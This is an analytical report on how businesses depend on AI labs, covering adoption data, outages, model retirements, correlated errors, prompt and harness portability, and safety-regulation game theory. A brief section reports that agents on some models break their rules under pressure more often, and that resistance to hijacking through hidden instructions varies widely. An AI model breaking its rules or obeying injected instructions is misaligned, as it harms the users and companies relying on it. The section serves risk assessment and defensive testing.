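The American company Ramp provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, so it can see which AI suppliers they pay. Its monthly index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment during the month as adoption (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of the businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 56.8 per cent paid for AI of any kind, according to Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

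The two labs' shares add up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of businesses paid for any AI. At least 28.6 per cent of businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must therefore have paid both labs.

The share of businesses using both labs has grown quickly. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, put it at 16 per cent in early 2026, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. In May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 52 per cent of the businesses using either lab used both, which works out at about 23 per cent of all businesses. To explain the earlier figures, Kharazian suggested that different teams might prefer different models, or that companies might be trying Anthropic before settling on one supplier. In the second case the overlap would eventually shrink, but it has kept growing, which so far favours the first explanation.

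Some of the growth could come from changes in the sample. In May, VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) described the index as covering more than 50,000 businesses, far fewer than Benaich's figure in October. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that the index leans heavily towards American companies and doesn't measure how much they use what they pay for. The index also undercounts Google, because many businesses get Gemini as part of their office software.

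Large companies are the biggest gap in the data. They often buy models on negotiated contracts or through a cloud marketplace, which brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many use other companies to manage their spending. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that owns shares in OpenAI, surveyed 100 senior executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that 81 per cent had three or more model families "in testing or production", up from 68 per cent less than a year before. A model in testing may be months away from real use, so the share of companies with three working suppliers is lower, perhaps much lower.

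Dataiku's *AI switching problem* reports a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers, in which 81 per cent said they expected to rely on two or more labs in 2026. Dataiku sells AI software and argues that companies should use several models.

### The largest supplier's share of spending

Two investors have estimated the largest lab's share of companies' spending on models. Each named the lab it had invested in as the largest, with just over half of that spending.

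Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic received 55 per cent of what businesses spend on calling models from their own software, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. OpenAI had 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, the firm combined its own estimates with a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers by the polling company Morning Consult between 8 and 26 September. Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56 per cent in January.

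Both estimates could be roughly right. They are eight months apart, a period in which Anthropic grew very fast, and Wang and colleagues left out start-ups, including the coding companies that buy a great deal from Anthropic. Neither investor is neutral, but both found that spending was far more concentrated than one would expect from the number of suppliers. A company that has contracts with three labs may still send most of its money, and probably most of its difficult work, to one of them.

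The table shows how the leading lab changes with the question.

| Source | Who and when | What it measured | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Judge Business School | Financial companies worldwide; published 2026 | Any use of a lab's models | OpenAI, 76 per cent |
| Kharazian | US businesses that pay through Ramp; October 2026 | Any payment in the month | Anthropic, 44.8 per cent |
| Wang and colleagues, investors in OpenAI | 100 executives at large companies; published January 2026 | Share of spending on models | OpenAI, about 56 per cent |
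| Menlo Ventures, investor in Anthropic | Nearly 400 US decision-makers, plus estimates; September 2026 | Share of spending on calling models from software | Anthropic, 55 per cent |

Spending also overstates reliance on expensive models. Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models handled 19 per cent of businesses' usage but received 4 per cent of their spending. An insurance company could spend very little on an open-weight model that sorts all its incoming email, but staff would notice within minutes if the model stopped working.

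Kharazian calculates that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers. The median company in that top 1 per cent spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, against $16.32 at the median company overall. Losing access to a lab's models would be an annoyance for most firms in the sample, while the severely dependent ones are a small group, mostly in technology, finance and technical services.

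In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service and support accounted for 13.3 per cent, up from 0.8 per cent in June. A company's customers notice immediately when its support chatbot stops working, whereas losing a coding assistant slows down its programmers.

### Why a second contract may not help

If a bank pays Anthropic for its programmers' coding agent and OpenAI for its customer chatbot, a survey would record two suppliers. But the chatbot contract alone wouldn't let the programmers switch to OpenAI if Claude became unavailable. Their software would have to be able to send requests to OpenAI, and the instructions and tools written for Claude would have to work with the new model. The bank's security team must have approved OpenAI for source code, and someone should have tested what the new model gets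 wrong and what it refuses to do. OpenAI would also need enough spare capacity when many other Claude customers may be trying to switch.

Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, provides the best measure of this difference. In August 2026 the news site VentureBeat surveyed 169 organisations with at least 100 employees about the platforms they use to run agents. OpenAI's platform was used by 75 of them, and 52 of those called it their main one. Anthropic's was used by 45, but only 17 of those called it their main one. The other 28 had built mainly on something else, so moving their agents to Anthropic's platform would have taken work.

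The survey does not reliably show which lab leads, because respondents chose to take part and the leading platform changed repeatedly between April and August as different people answered. But the gap between having a platform and building on it appeared in every company size and industry that Marshall examined.

Ramp is more optimistic about switching. It reports that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers came from another AI supplier, and argues that changing models is much less trouble than replacing a customer database or payroll system. Wang and colleagues found that switching costs were rising at large companies, many of which kept older OpenAI models because they worked well enough. The two findings mostly concern different products. An employee can replace one chat subscription with another in an afternoon, but a company that has built an agent into its claims system has to rebuild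 and retest part of it to change models. Experiments that replace one model with another measure switching costs more directly than surveys can.

A routing platform makes switching easier because it can send the same request to any of several labs. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found in August that 6.4 per cent of businesses that buy AI paid for such a platform. That is far below the half of AI buyers that pay both main labs. The share that can switch this way is probably higher than 6.4 per cent, since other businesses may route requests with their own software or through a cloud marketplace.

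Counts of suppliers can also include the same lab twice. Okta, whose software signs employees in to other companies' programs, examined records from more than 20,000 organisations up to June 2026 and found that most used more than one AI platform. These records show what people opened, so they are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire. But Okta counted platforms by the company that sells them. An organisation with ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 therefore has two, even if Microsoft's Copilot sends most of its requests to OpenAI's models and a failure at OpenAI could stop both.

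Surveys will probably miss more of this reliance as companies buy more of their AI software. Wang and colleagues found that large companies were moving from systems they had built towards software they buy, and 65 per cent preferred established suppliers such as Microsoft when they had the option. A technology manager who answers a survey can list the labs the company pays but may not know which labs its software suppliers pay. Cursor's customers, for example, learned about the Chinese model inside Composer 2 when a developer identified it.

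### Outages at the labs and the clouds

Labs and cloud companies record failures on public status pages and sometimes publish a longer account afterwards. The three largest clouds each had a failure lasting more than seven hours in 2025. Google Cloud's was on 12 June and Azure's was on 29 October. Amazon's lasted about fourteen and a half hours on 19 and 20 October, when a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of its databases spread through its Virginia data centres. That failure also took the AI search company Perplexity offline, along with many businesses unrelated to AI. On 10 June, a routine software update at OpenAI disconnected many of its servers and caused errors in ChatGPT and its business service for more than ten hours.

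A company that pays two labs is protected against a failure like OpenAI's in June if it can switch between them. It had less protection on 18 November 2025, when a failure at the internet company Cloudflare made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users at the same time. Both models still worked, but the services depended on Cloudflare, which few customers of either lab would have listed as an AI supplier. Cloudflare filters out attacks and automated traffic for many websites. The common-cause failure began when a database change doubled the size of a file that the filter depended on, and the filter's software could not load it. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

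The 18-day export order on Fable 5 lasted much longer than any of these outages, and about thirty times as long as Amazon's failure. Engineers had every reason to repair the technical faults quickly, but Fable 5's return depended on the government. A company that has planned only for technical outages might therefore have a fallback that works for an afternoon but not for three weeks.

Status pages give a rough idea of how often a service fails, but the company that runs the service writes them. It decides when errors are common enough to report, when an incident began and whether to call it an outage or "degraded performance". Uptime percentages can also sound better than they are. A service that works 99.5 per cent of the time is unavailable for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, and those hours may well fall during the working day, when demand is highest.

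Slow answers are harder to see in these records. If a model takes 40 seconds to answer instead of four, the status page may show no failure even as customers abandon a support chatbot. An integrator can measure this itself by recording how long each request takes and how many requests it has to repeat.

A status page may not show a fall in the quality of a model's answers. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computing systems made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of task, and in its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes, partly because its own tests had not detected the problem. Claude kept answering throughout, so a product built on it would have appeared to be working normally. Anthropic published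 a detailed account only afterwards, so customers could not have used it at the time to decide whether to switch.

### Notice before a model disappears

Labs also remove models on purpose. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice in 2025 before withdrawing GPT-4.5 from its business service, and Google Cloud gave more than five months for its Gemini 2.5 models in 2026. Sixty days is enough to test a successor for a writing tool, but a hospital that needs a clinical safety review before each change could easily run out of time.

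The notice period may not apply to every product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users after they objected. Developers who called GPT-4o from their own software never lost access.

A platform can also close while its models remain on sale elsewhere. GitHub Models gave developers a catalogue of models from different labs, a page for trying them and an endpoint for calling them from software. GitHub closed it to new customers in June 2026. On 1 July, GitHub (2026) announced that existing customers, including active users, would lose access on 30 July.

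The closure also covered customers who used access keys from their own accounts with a lab, because their software still reached the lab through GitHub. Developers who had chosen the service to avoid relying on a single lab had come to rely on GitHub instead. GitHub suggested switching to Microsoft Foundry or GitHub Copilot, both of which belong to its parent company, Microsoft.

GitHub gave users a very good warning of the closure by scheduling short interruptions, known as brownouts, on 16 and 23 July. Requests returned errors during each brownout, and then the service came back. A team that had forgotten an old program still used GitHub Models could find out on 16 July, with two weeks left to fix it. Any company can run the same test by blocking its main lab's endpoint for ten minutes on a quiet morning and seeing which products stop working.

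## What experiments and theory say about replacing one model with another

A company can test whether its fallback model answers by blocking its main lab's endpoint for ten minutes. The test can't show how often both suppliers would fail at the same time, or whether the fallback does the work as well as the main model and refuses the same dangerous requests.

### What a second supplier adds

If two labs are each down 0.5 per cent of the time, a company that uses only one of them loses about 44 hours of service a year. A company that can switch between them loses service only when both are down at the same time. If outages are independent, meaning that an outage at one lab doesn't make an outage at the other more likely, this happens 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

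Some causes hit both labs, though. Engineers often estimate their effect with what they call the beta-factor model:

share of time both are down ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the share of time each supplier is down, and β (beta) is the fraction of that downtime with a shared cause. If p is 0.005 and β is 0.2, shared causes take down both suppliers for 0.2 × 0.005, or 0.1 per cent, of the year (8.8 hours). Independent failures that happen to overlap add about 8 minutes. The total is roughly 9 hours, about forty times what it would be if all failures were independent.

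Even a β of 1 per cent would leave both labs down at the same time for 39 minutes a year, three times as long as if their failures were independent. Adding a third lab exposed to the same causes would remove almost all of the 8 minutes of coincidental downtime in the earlier example, but none of the 8.8 hours due to shared causes.

A shared cause could be a cloud region that hosts both labs' models, a government order that covers several labs, or a common flaw, such as an attack that works on both models and leads both labs to restrict them. Nobody has a good measurement of β for AI suppliers, and a few years of records from status pages would not be enough to estimate it. An average of 8.8 hours a year could mean an hour about every six weeks, or one 18-day shutdown every 49 years, like the one in June 2026 but covering both labs.

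The formula also assumes that switching always works. If the switch fails one time in ten, perhaps because the fallback model can't handle the company's prompts, the company loses another 4.4 hours a year, even if the models' outages have no shared causes. Testing the switch may therefore be worth more than signing a third contract.

### Do different labs' models make the same mistakes?

A second model can be available and still be wrong on the same questions as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would have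 produced a match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choices.

Buying from different companies helped only a little, since two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers on HELM only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models sharing more of their mistakes. An integrator that picks the best model from each of two labs may therefore get less variety than it expects. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

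*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges this way of measuring. Two models can fail the same question because it is hard, even if the models are unrelated. When Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty along with each model's ability, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when they were analysed alone, and the correlation between them appeared only when the analysis included other labs' models.

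If both of a company's models give the wrong answer to an unusual tax question, the customer is misinformed whether the question was hard or the labs trained on the same faulty web pages. The cause matters mainly when the company chooses a remedy. A third lab's model might avoid an error that came from shared training data, but a question that every model gets wrong needs a human expert.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation would appear even between models with nothing in common, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

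Programming gives a cleaner test, because a computer can check each answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million test cases, and two or more programs failed together on 429 of them. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An integrator's badly written instructions could likewise mislead both its main model and its fallback.

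Combining programs still greatly reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, but groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

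A company can do somewhat better by choosing models that differ from each other. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similar the answers of 38 models were by compressing them in pairs, since similar texts compress better together. They picked groups of five models whose answers had little structure in common. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

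Shared weaknesses matter most when one model checks another, as in Copilot's Researcher, where a second model can revise the first one's draft. If both models have the same weakness, the second will miss the first one's mistake. Shared weaknesses matter less for a fallback model, which works alone once the main model is unavailable. Staff may find a fallback with familiar weaknesses easier to use, because they already know what to check.

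### When prompts and agents run on another model

Verint, which sells software for call centres, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried eleven other models with the prompt it had written for Haiku. Verint rejected both of OpenAI's open-weight models because they could not reliably produce the format the rest of the software required. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, which Verint fixed by adding examples to the prompt.

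On Verint's own test questions, Haiku answered "I don't know" 11.7 per cent of the time and the larger Qwen3-235B only 1 per cent. Qwen3-235B also gave more correct answers than Haiku, so its low rate does not seem to come from guessing, which would be dangerous. Amazon's Nova Micro did worse, with about nine fewer correct answers per hundred. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files. Rewriting the prompt for Nova 2 Lite brought no clear improvement, so the old prompt already worked well with the new model.

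Verint had advance notice and could mostly choose among newer models, while a company that loses its best model overnight may have to move to a weaker one. Even a planned change can be slow. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model version the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a set procedure.

Prompts carefully tuned for one model transfer less well to others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested eleven models on 400 reasoning questions, giving each model prompts tuned for the others. Accuracy was 1.4 per cent lower on average than with an ordinary prompt. The effect depends on the model receiving the prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5 to 17.6 per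 cent. Shortening prompts to save money can also make them less portable. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that two models' shortened prompts worked on all five other models tested, but became less portable when the researchers allowed further shortening.

Agents depend on a harness as well as a prompt. Four studies took a harness developed with one model and ran it with others. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) covers repairing security flaws, *MemoHarness* (2026) command-line work, *Harness^2* (2026) coding and office tasks, and *SelfSearch* (2026) fixing software faults. The table compares each model's score in the transferred harness with its score in a standard one.

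| Study | Model the harness was developed with | Model that then used it | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Building* | Muse-Glimmer-30B | GPT-OSS-120B | −12.2 |
| *Reinforcement Building* | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Gemma-4-31B | +24.5 |
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5.3 |
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | +23.3 |
| *Harness^2* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.6 in coding, +1.1 in office work |
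| *SelfSearch* | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | +1.6 and +3.3, for two versions |

Most of these changes are improvements, which suggests that a good harness contains general methods that help many models. Gemma-4-31B gained even more, 32.2 points, from a harness built for it. But a company that loses its main model needs to compare the replacement's score with the original's. With the *MemoHarness* harness, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80.6 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.3. A company that switched from Codex to this Claude model would complete over a quarter fewer tasks, even though the harness transferred successfully. A stronger Claude model would probably narrow the gap.

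Few developers seem to prepare for a switch. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined public GitHub projects that had used models since retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82 per cent of the changes to another model came after the old one had shut down. Only 3 per cent of the changes were in projects that already sent requests through a layer designed to reach several models. The layer made those changes smaller, but 70 per cent of them still came after the shutdown.

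The amount of work depended on what the developers had built. The typical change added 6 lines of code for a program that only sent prompts, 63 for an agent and 693 for a program built on a specially trained version of the old model. Where developers named the new model, only 8 per cent switched to another company's model, while a further 16 per cent added a second supplier and kept the first. In some programs the failure was hidden, as in one that identified animal breeds and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

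These figures probably exaggerate the problem for large businesses. Many public projects have no paying users, and 45 per cent of the genuine late changes Kim's team checked were planned updates that mentioned no breakdown. Longer notice clearly helped projects change on time. Anthropic typically gave around two months' notice, and about 89 per cent of changes away from its models came late, compared with 13 per cent for an OpenAI service that gave a full year.

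### Do the safeguards carry over?

There is less evidence about refusals than about performance. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents under pressure to break their rules kept to them 97.1 per cent of the time when running on Google's Gemma, 94.5 per cent on DeepSeek and 93.8 per cent on GLM. Switching from Gemma to GLM would lower compliance by only 3.3 percentage points but more than double the rate of rule-breaking, from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent. That difference would soon matter in an agent that handles thousands of payments a day.

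Resistance to hijacking through hidden instructions can change much more. The American government's 2025 evaluation found a twelvefold difference between agents running on DeepSeek models and those running on American models, which is the clearest evidence that switching without testing is risky. The evaluation compared models rather than a finished product before and after an emergency change, so a product with good controls of its own might suffer less.

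A new model can also share the old one's weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises research showing that inputs designed to fool one model often fool other models with a similar structure. If a company changes labs because of a new attack, it should test the replacement against that attack before relying on it.

Safeguards outside the model are the most likely to survive when a company replaces Claude with another model. The integrator's permissions, filters and logs stay in place, provided its software applies them to the new model. The integrator loses Claude's training to refuse certain requests and any classifier that Anthropic runs. It could compare the two models by sending both the same few hundred dangerous requests and hijacking attempts through its real product and counting how many succeed.

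### A game about safety effort

Safety also depends on how much effort each company makes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this as a game between a company that makes a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a particular use, which correspond to a lab and an integrator. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and the game has five steps:

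1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the lab, the integrator or both.
2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue. The lab's share is δ (delta).
3. The lab raises safety to a level x, at a cost of c₀x².
4. The integrator raises it further to y, at a cost of c₁(y − x)².
5. The product earns ry, so a safer product earns more, and the companies divide the money.

Either company can refuse to take part, in which case both get nothing. Otherwise their payoffs are:

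lab: δry − c₀x²

integrator: (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, the integrator earns half a unit in revenue for each unit of safety it adds, while each further addition costs more than the last. It does best by adding 0.25, whatever the lab has done. The lab can predict this, and it also does best by adding 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

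Now suppose the regulator requires the integrator to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the product's existing safety level of 0.50, and requires nothing of the lab. If the lab does nothing, the integrator must provide all 0.49 itself. That costs 0.2401 and earns 0.245, so the integrator still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The lab collects 0.245 for no effort, which is more than it earned before, so it stops contributing and safety falls to 0.49.

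| Rule | Lab's contribution | Final safety | Lab's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Integrator must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Lab must reach 0.50 and integrator 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule makes the integrator replace whatever the lab leaves out. Without the rule, the integrator would add only its usual 0.25, and the lab's share of the revenue would shrink.

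A fall of 0.01 is trivial, but with an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 reduces its safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.50 makes the product safer even if the lab does very little. In the paper's version of the example, the companies renegotiate their shares after learning the rule, and safety still ends at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this form, some weak rule on the integrator alone will reduce safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

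Regulating both companies can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits. In the table's last row, safety doubles and each profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not reach this result by simply promising to, because once the lab had raised safety to 0.50, the integrator would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1, and the lab would end up worse off than with no agreement. A legal minimum lets each company rely on the other to do its part.

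### Where real contracts differ from the game

In the game, the integrator can make up for anything the lab neglects. Microsoft can restrict what Claude opens in Copilot, but it can't easily retrain Claude to resist hidden instructions. If a lab neglected that kind of safety, an integrator under a strict rule might have to drop the model, which would give the lab a reason to keep contributing to safety.

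The game also has only one lab. A real integrator can threaten to buy from a competing lab, and the threat is more believable if the integrator's prompts and harness work on that lab's model. Besides protecting against outages, portability could therefore encourage labs to invest in safety. But an integrator might also use it to switch to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards.

In the game, customers can see how safe a product is and pay for safety. In 2026, most actual buyers seemed to care more about performance and price, and few could measure how well a model resisted attack. If buyers paid nothing for safety, neither company would provide any without a rule, so even a weak rule would help. The game's result is most worrying for products whose buyers already reward safety and whose regulator sets a minimum slightly below the level those buyers already get.

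A lab also sells the same model to many companies, so Anthropic would be unlikely to weaken Claude for everyone because one country had set a minimum for banking software. The laws now in force are not the kind that backfires in the game, because the EU's AI Act places duties on both labs and integrators, and California's SB 53 applies almost entirely to labs. Rules from a bank regulator that can give orders to banks but not to their AI suppliers come closer to the kind that backfires.

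### When everyone chooses the best algorithm

Choosing the most accurate model may be good for a company but bad for its industry. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this can happen even if the model never goes down. In the paper's game, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own judgement or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

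If two firms use the same algorithm to choose from the same applicants, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm had used its own judgement, it might have spotted someone the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there can be a more accurate algorithm that each firm is better off using, regardless of what the other firm does, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if neither used it.

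The proof depends on two conditions. When two independent rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. A firm must also do better, on average, when a less accurate competitor chooses before it.

The argument starts from an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose competitor uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own human judgement. At that point, two hires by algorithm have the same total quality as a human's first pick plus a human's pick after the algorithm has chosen. That second pick would be better if another human had chosen first, because a less accurate human would leave better candidates. Two firms using human judgement therefore hire better candidates in total than two firms using the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, each firm has a definite reason to adopt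 it, but the two still do worse in total than if both had used human judgement.

This proves that harm is possible, but the evidence on its size is mixed. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 real models. Firms did worst when they all used the same model and best with the newest model from each of several companies. Those newest models made similar mistakes, but their accuracy outweighed the lack of variety. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the danger to overall welfare does not seem serious.

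The risk may be greater for individual applicants. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had chosen at random, almost everyone would have got at least one interview. When different AI models ranked the applicants, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, but using many models did not give the rest a fresh chance at each firm.

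The hiring game depends on firms competing for something only one of them can have. Lending and share trading are similar, but ordinary office work mostly isn't, because one company can use Claude to correct a spreadsheet without stopping another from getting the right answer. Companies also give the same model different instructions and data, so they won't always get the same ranking.

The spare capacity of other labs is a scarce resource for office software. Each company that uses Claude can sensibly name the same OpenAI model as its fallback, but if they all switch at once during a Claude outage, the extra demand could make OpenAI's model fail too.
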